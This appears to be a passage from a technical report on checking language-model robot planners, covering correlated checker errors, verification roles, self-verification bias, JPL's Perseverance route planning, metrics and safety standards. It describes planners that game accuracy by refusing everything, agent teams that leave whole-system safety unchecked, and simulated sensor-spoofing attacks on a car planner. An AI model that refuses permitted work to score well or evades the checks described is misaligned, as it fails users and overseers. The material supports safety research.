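P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. That share rises to 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26 and to 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36.

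Those two correlations are averages from their tests of 15 open-weight models, which used a simple classifier on each model's internal activations. The higher one is for pairs from the same family and the lower one for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families. Accuracy therefore matters more than the developer when choosing a second model.

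Other studies report very different rates of shared errors, partly because they count different sets of questions. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error just as consistently only 9.6% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. This figure leaves out every question that at least one of the models got right. *Correlated Errors* also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so pairs of leading planners may be less able to catch each other's mistakes.

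Gorbett and colleagues can prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They present a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, both have made an error. A robot's checker could do the same with "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed". The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

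Planner agreement and camera images could both fail to reveal that a carton of milk has gone sour. Five planners might all judge the milk fresh because the carton looks new, and no camera image would contradict them. A sixth planner looking at the same picture would add little, but a sensor that responds to spoilage would supply the missing measurement.

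## Dividing the checking among separate roles

A sensor that detects sour milk is useful only if some part of the robot is responsible for reading it before the carton goes into the bin. Engineers can define each checking job as a verification role with its own inputs, output and measure of success. A program, a model or a person can fill the role. *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for simulated tests from six roles and tries it on a car with a language-model planner.

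### One cycle at an intersection

The car has to cross a four-way intersection that it may share with other vehicles and pedestrians. Its planner, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters, receives two camera images and text summaries of the lidar, radar and other sensor readings. It answers with a maneuver such as "wait" or "accelerate". DURA-CPS calls this planner the generator. The simulation advances in cycles of 100 milliseconds, and the roles act in a fixed order:

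1. The simulator updates the traffic and the sensor readings.
2. The generator proposes a maneuver.
3. The safety monitor predicts the paths of all detected objects and flags the maneuver as unsafe if the car would come too close to one.
4. The security assessor watches the sensor data and, in this experiment, decides when to stage an attack.
5. The fault injector carries out the attack, either by adding an obstacle that doesn't exist or by making a real car's path look more dangerous than it is.
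6. The performance oracle tracks how long the crossing takes and how abruptly the car speeds up or brakes.
7. If the monitor has raised a flag, the recovery planner replaces the maneuver with an emergency brake.
8. The simulator carries out the final action.

An obstacle that the fault injector adds in step 5 can affect the generator only in the next cycle, when the sensor summary lists it. The generator then typically proposes braking hard, and the monitor judges that maneuver.

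The researchers ran six scenarios 15 times each, 90 runs in all:

| Scenario | Runs with an unsafe flag | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Congestion | 3 | 1 |
| Conflicting traffic | 5 | 2 |
| Ghost obstacle | 13 | 1 |
| Falsified path of a real car | 9 | 3 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 | 1 |
| All | 35 (38.9%) | 8 (8.9%) |

The two attack scenarios produced 22 of the 35 flagged runs. In three runs, falsified paths also made the planner so cautious that the car never found a gap and waited until the simulation timed out. With only 15 runs per scenario, these rates all have wide margins of error.

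### What the intersection test leaves open

The safety monitor and the recovery planner use the same geometric check. If the check misses a cyclist, the monitor doesn't flag the danger and the recovery planner doesn't brake. The recovery planner therefore lets the system respond to detected dangers but doesn't make it more likely to detect them.

Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues did not run the system without the recovery planner, so the number of collisions it prevented is unknown. Subtracting the 8 collisions from the 35 flagged runs doesn't give that number, because some flags may have been false alarms. They judged from inspecting near misses that the emergency brake had prevented collisions, but running the same traffic with and without the brake would be a stronger test. They also report flags and collisions as separate totals, so the monitor's detection rate is unknown.

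Another weakness is that the recovery planner can only brake as hard as possible. When the planner reacted to ghost obstacles, the monitor often flagged it for braking too abruptly, which harder braking cannot correct.

In the 13 flagged runs with a ghost obstacle, the planner followed the text summary, which reported an obstacle, although the camera images showed none. As with the car that braked for a false sensor report, these runs are not hallucinations when judged against the planner's input, because the summary was part of that input. A role that compared the summary with the images could have reported the conflict. DURA-CPS has no such role, and its developers leave hallucination and prompt sensitivity to future roles and metrics.

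### Six roles for the two faults

The design in the table borrows its division into roles from DURA-CPS and fills those roles with methods from separate studies, which tested them alone or in small combinations. How well all six would work together is unknown.

| Role | Input | Output | Timing | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding checker | The plan's claims about objects and states, plus evidence that the planner did not produce | Supported, contradicted or unknown, for each claim | Before the plan starts and before each action | Detection rate and false-alarm rate for false claims |
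| Infeasible-task tester | Requests in scenes that lack something the task needs | Refusal, question or plan | Before deployment and after each change of model or prompt | Share of impossible requests that the planner declines or questions, and share of possible ones that it wrongly declines |
| Paraphrase tester | Equivalent wordings, each run many times in the same scenes | Success rate for each wording | Before deployment and after each change of model or prompt | Worst case, and spread beyond what chance would produce |
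| Specification checker | The plan and a set of approved rules | Pass, or the rule and step that failed | Before the plan starts and before each action | Share of rule-breaking plans caught, and share of formulas with the intended meaning |
| Consequence checker | The proposed action and a simulation, then sensor readings | Predicted harm, or a mismatch between expected and actual results | Before and after each action | Share of harmful or failed actions caught, and false-alarm rate |
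| Fallback controller | An alarm and readings from its own sensors | A stop or another simple, safe action | As soon as a check fails | Harm with and without it from the same starting states, and time to reach a safe state |

The two testers look for weaknesses that developers can fix, or that should restrict where the robot may work. They never see the plan the robot is about to carry out. The other four roles operate while the robot is running.

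Suppose the owner says, "Throw away the sour milk." Two cartons of milk are on the counter, and the bin has a lid. The planner proposes to pick up carton 2, go to the bin, open the lid and drop the carton in.

The two testers did their work before the robot reached this kitchen. The infeasible-task tester gave the planner the same request in a kitchen where all the milk was fresh. A good planner reports that it finds no sour milk, while one biased toward completing tasks throws out a fresh carton. The paraphrase tester compared the plans for "throw out the spoiled milk" and "bin the milk that has gone off" with the plan for the original wording. It also tried "throw away the milk", which should change the plan.

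In the kitchen, the grounding checker looks up both cartons and the bin in an object list from a separate detector. It finds all three, but it finds no evidence that carton 2 is sour, so it marks that claim as unknown. The robot then reads the date on the carton or asks the owner.

The specification checker applies the rule

¬drop_in_bin U bin_open

and the plan passes because the robot opens the bin first. If the planner had forgotten the lid, the checker would have returned the faulty step.

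The consequence checker simulates the movement and predicts that the open carton will tip and spill, so the planner chooses a more upright grip. The checker also predicts that one carton will remain on the counter after the grasp. If the camera still shows two, the hand is probably empty, and the robot should try again before going to the bin.

On the way, a child runs in front of the robot. The fallback controller detects the child with a proximity sensor, without using the planner's scene description, and stops the robot while keeping the carton upright. Cutting power to the motors would be simpler, but the robot might drop the carton.

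### Checking consequences before and after an action

Published systems cover both halves of the consequence checker's job. *PerceptTwin* (2026) reconstructs a scene as a simulation and runs the plan there. A language-model judge receives the results of the planner's actions but is otherwise isolated from the planner. The simulation can show that a movement fails even when the written plan looks sensible. The judge in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reads household plans without a simulator or camera images, so it can check much less. It can find a pointless or contradictory step, but it can't tell whether there is a cup on the table.

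*As Expected?* (2026) describes a method in which a model states what it expects an action to do, and a verifier then compares this expectation with the observation. With Qwen3.6-Flash in both roles, the verifier correctly judged 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%). The hard cases required it to interpret changes in objects or in how they were arranged, which a kitchen robot has to do after almost every grasp.

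### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same faults, the pair still misses 20%. The pair could miss none if each check caught everything the other missed. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared errors, a correlation of 0.4 between the misses raises the pair's miss rate from 4% to about 10%.

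Checks that share an input tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that two checks read only the scene description, and that 15% of faults are invisible there because perception missed an object. Each check also misses about 6% of the visible faults, so it misses about 20% of all faults. Even if the misses on visible faults are independent, the two checks together miss 15.3% of all faults. A third check of the same kind would reduce this to 15.0%. A cheap sensor that detects some of the missing objects would help far more, even if it were unreliable.

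### When the checker is a language model

If the checker is a language model that reads the planner's prompt, it works from the same incomplete scene description and the same ambiguous request, so wording that misleads the planner may mislead the checker too. If both are the same model, they also share any flaws learned in training.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only seven of the 45 invalid plans and one of the 55 valid ones. A conventional program that checked plans against the rules of the task was much more useful. GPT-4's first plans were valid in 40 of 100 problems, and revising them with the program's feedback raised this to 88.

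Models newer than GPT-4 have a similar fault. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small vision-language models check answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were also more likely to accept their own errors than another model's, even though each check ran in a fresh session. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. The models did worse on medical images than on everyday ones, so the acceptance rate is probably lower than 71% in kitchens.

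A narrower question did help. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh session then reported that detail without seeing either answer. This lowered the false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the answer. A grounding checker could likewise report whether there is a gap between the drawer front and the cabinet, instead of judging whether the plan is right to treat the drawer as open.

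A different model is another possible remedy. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the author:

- It has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- It has no memory of earlier reviews.
- It is not subordinate to the author.
- It is a different model.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. Lightweight outside reviewers did no better than the original model.

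Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%.

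*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that shared blind spots can even make a larger panel worse than a smaller one. If a certain kind of false claim fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine judges accepts it 73% of the time, even if they vote independently.

Other evidence is more favorable to mixed panels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models shared only 16% to 21% of their errors when they judged the work of research and coding agents. Two independent checkers that each err in 20% of cases would share about 11% of their combined errors, so the models' overlap is modest. Kohli's questions included many on which people disagree, which may have pushed the models toward the same mistakes. Neither study's figure is a safe assumption for a robot. Developers can run the planned pair of checks on the same set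 of known faults, count how many get past both, and repeat the test when the planner changes.

### When every agent leaves the whole to another

Separate roles can also miss errors that none of them is assigned to check for. In the kitchen, the grounding checker could confirm that carton 1 exists, the specification checker could find no broken rule, and the consequence checker could correctly predict that the carton will land in the bin. The fresh milk would still be thrown away, because no role checked whether the owner meant this carton.

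*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a study unrelated to DURA-CPS, found a similar problem in teams of language-model agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

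With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

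Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any part of it, worked better. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher with a safety lead than with the ordinary team, 15 points higher with a safety document from the manager, and 32 points higher with both. Only the combination worked reliably across models.

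All five models were versions of Claude, and none of the tasks involved a robot. The teams were also trading off safety against cost, which differs from overlooking a fault. Still, the failure of the added reviewers is a warning for any design that gives each language model one part to check. A kitchen robot needs one role or person responsible for the whole action, with the authority to stop it. The designers of conventional programs can also leave work to one another, even though the programs themselves don't.

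### People and simulation on a Mars drive

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) divided the checking between software and people when Claude planned routes for the Perseverance rover. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time if something goes wrong. Nearly all the checking has to happen before JPL sends the commands.

According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analyzed orbital images and terrain slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a digital twin of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025 and 246 meters two days later.

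The human reviewers used evidence that the planner lacked. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers had images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. The images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover drivers divided the route more finely there. Claude had already criticized and revised its own waypoints, but it could not have found this detail by rereading the orbital images.

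A third layer limited what the rover could do by itself. On the second drive, its self-driving software could choose paths only inside the "keep-in zones" shown in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*. Human drivers had also set the first stretch of that route from the rover's own images. JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which is true only of the waypoints Claude proposed. After the drive, the planners could use a reconstruction to see why the software had chosen one path over another, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains.

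In terms of the six roles, the digital twin was a consequence checker, the drivers using ground images were a grounding checker, and the keep-in zones were a specification that the rover's software had to follow. Two successful drives can't show how often Claude's routes would have failed without these checks. The engineers reported making only minor changes to the routes, and they expect the method to halve planning time even though people still review each route.

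### The case for fewer roles

A review like JPL's is too slow for most machines. DURA-CPS completes all its roles every 100 milliseconds only because the simulation pauses traffic while they compute, and its developers acknowledge that this would be impossible on a real road. If a language-model reviewer takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to answer, a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels 35 to 70 meters in that time. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) also warns that language-model queries may be too slow for driving and medical robots.

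Each added checker also stops some correct plans. If the grounding, specification and consequence checkers each have a 5% false-alarm rate, and their false alarms are independent, together they stop about 14% of correct plans. Owners who see their robot halt that often may start approving every plan without reviewing it.

Samani and Atkeson treat the decision to check as a comparison of costs. In the GPT-4 experiment, checking was worthwhile only if

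7 × (cost of a bad plan) > 100 × (cost of a check) + (cost of rejecting a good plan)

If a bad plan takes the owner ten minutes to clean up and a needless rejection wastes one minute, the check has to take less than about 41 seconds to be worth running. A system can check less often once a planner has proved reliable, but it should keep checking a random sample, because otherwise nobody would notice if the planner got worse. *As Expected?* saves time by skipping the check for actions that only gather information.

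Ferrando argues that when a monitor filters a language model's suggestions, it must remain clear who is responsible for the result. If six roles come from several suppliers, each supplier could claim after an accident that another should have caught the fault. A system with one well-tested monitor and one fallback controller is easier to understand, and its owner knows whom to contact about a fault.

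These objections apply most strongly to language-model reviewers. The rule monitors in the medical-evacuation tests and the physical checks on the power grid each took less than a hundredth of a second. The infeasible-task and paraphrase testers add no delay while the robot works, and one team can run both.

Developers should therefore check that each role catches faults the others miss, by removing it and repeating the same tests. For the evacuation agent, this comparison justified all three monitors, because removing any one let more forbidden sequences succeed. *SafeOrchestrate* (2026), which combines grounding with rule checks for networked devices, was more reliable than a language model alone. The two parts have not yet been tested separately, so the improvement could come almost entirely from one of them.

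## Metrics for planners and for the detectors that watch them

Removing a check and repeating the tests shows what that check contributes, but the result depends on what is counted. The measure could be how often the planner makes a mistake, how often a detector catches the mistake, or how often harm follows. These rates are easy to confuse, but a system can do well on one and badly on the others.

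### From a mistake to harm

Suppose that a fraction f of plans contain a hallucination, that a detector catches a fraction d of those, and that every caught plan ends in a safe stop. If a missed hallucination causes harm with probability s, and a plan without a hallucination causes harm with probability u, the share of plans that cause harm is

h = f · (1 − d) · s + (1 − f) · u

For a robot with f = 1%, d = 80%, s = 10% and u = 0.1%, the first term is 2 in 10,000 and the second is about 10 in 10,000. Eliminating hallucinations would prevent only about a sixth of the harm. The rest comes from plans in which every object is real, such as putting the knife in the toy box. The formula leaves out harm caused by needless stops.

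Many hallucinations never become actions. In Bahi and Masrur's simulated power grid, 90% of the episodes with an inserted error led to no hallucinated action, even without protection. A kitchen robot given a goal that names a nonexistent bucket may just stand still.

Counting alarms also can't replace counting harm. In the intersection tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, the safety monitor flagged many more runs with a ghost obstacle than runs with conflicting traffic, but conflicting traffic led to two collisions and the ghost obstacle to one.

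A planner's error rate means little without its unit of counting and its tolerance. Bahi and Masrur's forecaster got 0.46% of its load claims wrong, but because each message contains many claims, 17.3% of its messages had at least one wrong load. The tolerance matters even more, since halving it raises the 0.46% to 3.3% and doubling it lowers the 0.46% to 0.016%.

### How many alarms are real

GridAnchor, the detector in that study, caught 81.4% of faulty messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator's experience also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are faulty before any checking. The table shows the same detector applied to 100,000 outputs at two base rates. The first, 3.7%, is the share of faulty messages in the detection test, which included inserted errors. The second, 0.38%, is the dispatcher's error rate when no errors were inserted.

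| | 3.7% faulty | 0.38% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 3,700 | 380 |
| Caught | 3,012 | 309 |
| Missed | 688 | 71 |
| False alarms | 963 | 996 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 76% | 24% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second, three of every four alarms are false. Even if it caught all 380 faults, only 28% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 76%, even at the original detection rate. As planners improve and faults become rarer, a detector needs a lower false-alarm rate for people to keep taking its alarms seriously.

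The figures in the second column also depend on the assumption that the detector catches natural faults at the same rate as inserted ones, but the rate for natural faults may be higher or lower. GridAnchor flagged only 27% of natural errors in load forecasts at a setting with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that setting, roughly one load alarm in 40 would be real. But it flagged all 18 of the dispatcher's natural misstatements about curtailment, although catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 15%.

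Measuring detection on natural faults takes a lot of work because someone has to find the faults the detector missed. In the second column, about 98,700 outputs raise no alarm, and 71 of them are faulty. An inspector checking these at random would have to read about 1,400 to find one missed fault. Testing with inserted faults takes much less work and is a reasonable way to compare detectors during development, but a claim about performance in use needs at least some natural faults.

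### How many runs are enough

The car in the intersection tests had no collisions in 15 runs with light traffic. If its true collision rate were p, the probability of n runs without a collision would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 15 runs, the exact value is 18%, so a car that crashed at nearly one in five light-traffic crossings could still have produced this result.

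Showing that a planner's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. One failure raises the total needed to about 4,700 runs, and two raise it to about 6,300. To pass reliably, a planner has to be much better than the target. With a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, it would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

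The word "independent" is easy to overlook. A developer could reach 3,000 runs by testing 100 phrasings in each of 30 kitchens. But if the planner mistakes a knife for a spoon in one kitchen, it will probably do so for most of the 100 phrasings, and if it recognizes the knife, all 100 will probably go well. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes applies here too. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs in the same kitchen, 100 phrasings are worth

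100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

independent runs. The whole test is then worth about 144 runs, and a clean record would support a failure rate below roughly 2%, not 0.1%. If the outcome depended entirely on the kitchen, the test would be worth 30 runs and the limit would be close to 10%.

Published robot tests run many episodes on few tasks. Wang and colleagues ran 12,276 paraphrase episodes per policy, all rewording the same ten tasks. This supports firm conclusions about the effect of wording on those tasks, but very weak ones about other tasks. The researchers also note that the deviations they report between runs are not confidence intervals. Adding more phrasings helps measure how wording affects a planner, but testing in more kitchens would be a better use of the same effort for estimating how often it fails in people's homes.

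### A short report for a planner

A single score can't distinguish a planner that invents objects from one that refuses too often. Six metrics would cover the main weaknesses and still fit on a page. Each metric can be gamed, so the table pairs it with a second number that would reveal the gaming.

| Entry | How to game it | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, separately for feasible and infeasible tasks | Refuse, or write plans too vague to contain a false claim | Share of feasible tasks completed |
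| Correct-refusal rate on infeasible tasks | Refuse everything | Share of feasible versions of the same tasks that the planner refused |
| Success with the worst phrasing | Test few phrasings, or discard the hardest as "not equivalent" | Number of phrasings, runs and scenes, and every discarded phrasing |
| Response to real changes of meaning | Test only large, obvious changes | Results for changes of a single word or object |
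| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Insert crude faults, or choose the threshold after seeing the test results | Detection rate on natural faults, and their base rate |
| Harm after fallback | Test easy scenes, or stop whenever in doubt | Harm without the fallback in the same scenes, and tasks completed |

The first entry has two parts because a combined rate would depend mostly on how many impossible requests the testers included. Using CHAIR here would add another problem, since a planner can lower its score by mentioning more real objects without hallucinating any less.

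The third entry is there because ordinary success rates no longer distinguish between robot policies, as the paraphrase tests by Wang and colleagues showed. The fourth detects policies that do equally well with every phrasing because they ignore the instruction.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, show how well a system can score by refusing. They asked four small and medium-sized language models whether to allow typed commands to industrial machines, such as "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". This command is acceptable when the light curtain, a protective beam, is clear, but not when it is blocked. Of the 50 cases, 33 were unsafe, so a program that denied every command would be right 66% of the time. Fifteen commands appeared twice, in machine states that required opposite answers. The paired score gives credit only when both answers are right,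 so constant refusal scores zero.

Ordinary accuracy wrongly ranked Llama 3.1 8B above Mistral 7B. Even with the safety rules and the machine's state in its input, Llama denied 94% of the cases. It was right 68% of the time but solved none of the 15 pairs. Mistral 7B was right only 56% of the time but solved four pairs, so it was at least sometimes using the state. The best model, Mistral Small 24B, solved 13 pairs.

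None of the models could reliably solve the pairs without the machine's state. A model that receives the same text twice, and allows the command with probability q, gets on average q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two opposite answers right. Testers should therefore check that a planner's input contained what the right answer depends on before blaming the planner for a wrong one. The test is small, its authors wrote the commands and most of the rules, and no command ran on real or simulated equipment, so it is poor evidence of how reliable these models are. But the weakness of plain accuracy follows from arithmetic and would be the same in a larger test.

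Kitchen tests can use the same pairing. The planner would get credit for the sour-milk request only if it both threw out the sour carton when there was one and reported the problem when all the milk was fresh.

A developer can make any of the six entries misleading by repeating a test and publishing only the best result. A planner with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the developer repeats that test ten times without disclosing it, the chance of at least one failure-free result to publish rises to 40%. Registering the test plan in advance and publishing every attempt would prevent this. Having an outside tester use scenes the developer has never seen would also make it harder to tune a planner to the test.

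### What safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a light curtain that stops a press. The general standard is IEC 61508, from which several industries have derived their own. Engineers who find a hazard that needs reducing add a safety function and give it a target Safety Integrity Level, or SIL (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). The table shows the limits on failure rates in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for functions that operate continuously or more than once a year. The last column applies the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate each level allows.

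| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

The tests in this field are far smaller. GridAnchor kept every voltage within limits for 16 simulated days, or 384 hours. If the inserted errors had been typical of real operation, that record would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 130 hours, nearly 800 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. A hundred robots running continuously could collect 300,000 hours in about four months, but those hours could be counted together only if nobody updated the planner in the meantime.

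Conventional software is not usually assigned its level through such tests. Its faults are systematic, meaning they come from design rather than wear, so IEC 61508 relies mainly on evidence about how the software was developed. This includes documented requirements, reviews, tests, and techniques that become stricter at higher levels. Language models fit this approach poorly because nobody wrote their behavior down as requirements.

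ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into class I, which can meet existing standards as is; class II, which needs additional measures; and class III, for which no adequate set of measures is known. The document sets no pass mark for language models. Nemko, a certification company, points out that it offers guidance, not mandatory requirements.

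The next edition of IEC 61508 will make this distinction more formal. According to the draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, part 1 applies directly to class I software, and to class II only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A large language model would be hard to place in class I. Under the draft, a SIL can also apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a language-model planner, even though the planner itself had no SIL.

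These rules are not yet final. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists the vote on part 1 as closed on November 13, 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The part of TS 22440 that gives examples of application was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

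Two other standards are closer to the faults of a planner. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera system misses a pedestrian at dusk. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable by targets they set and justify themselves. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It specifies what the argument must address but sets no maximum rate of collisions or hallucinations. The six-entry report could be part of the evidence under either standard, but the developer would still have to argue that the numbers were good enough.

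### Approving the planner or only its safeguards

Some researchers see statistical testing as a route to approving the planner itself. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) argues that measures such as the rate of unsafe actions can contribute quantitative evidence to a functional-safety analysis. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 provides a precedent in an annex on using failure-free runs to assess existing software. The annex requires, among other things, that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in use and that runs be independent. Testers can come close to meeting these conditions for a planner that handles a narrow range of requests in a warehouse with a fixed layout. This is much harder for a household robot, because nobody has a representative sample of what people will ask for, how they will word it, and what their kitchens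 will be like.

ISO/IEC warns that continuously improving a model undermines its verification, because the model's behavior moves away from what the testers examined. Strictly, the count of runs restarts at zero with each new version of the planner, so a developer with a fleet of 100 robots who updates the planner every month could never collect the hours needed for SIL 1.

The opposing view is that only the safeguards around the model can be approved. Ferrando considers it impossible to fully verify a language model's internals, and suggests that regulators may instead require runtime monitors combined with statistical measures of confidence. ISO/IEC's guidance covers an even more conservative design, in which conventional safety functions protect people from AI-controlled equipment. For example, if a pressure mat and a certified speed limiter enforce the arm's speed limit, the engineer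 can replace the model without repeating the safety assessment for that hazard.

Testing a safeguard can also take far fewer runs than testing a planner. With no errors inserted, Bahi and Masrur's dispatcher chose an unsafe action about once in 52 test days, or 1,248 hours. If a safeguard missed 1 in 100 such actions, unsafe actions would get through at about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1. Showing a miss rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 independent challenges without a miss, compared with 300,000 hours of testing the dispatcher and safeguard together. Because the dispatcher's rate is estimated from a single unsafe action, the true rate could be almost five times as high. The safeguard would then have to miss no more than about 1 in 400, which would take some 1,200 challenges to show. The calculation also assumes that the challenges resemble the planner's natural errors.

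The safeguards view is more convincing wherever a simple sensor can detect the hazard. But no certified sensor can tell that the bottle in the robot's hand is medicine the owner needs, or that the free surface is a child's toy box. For hazards like these, the safeguard would also have to interpret the scene and the request, and its developers would face the same shortage of independent test cases as the planner's developers. Until they have enough test cases, the owner can keep medicines and knives in a cupboard the robot can't open.
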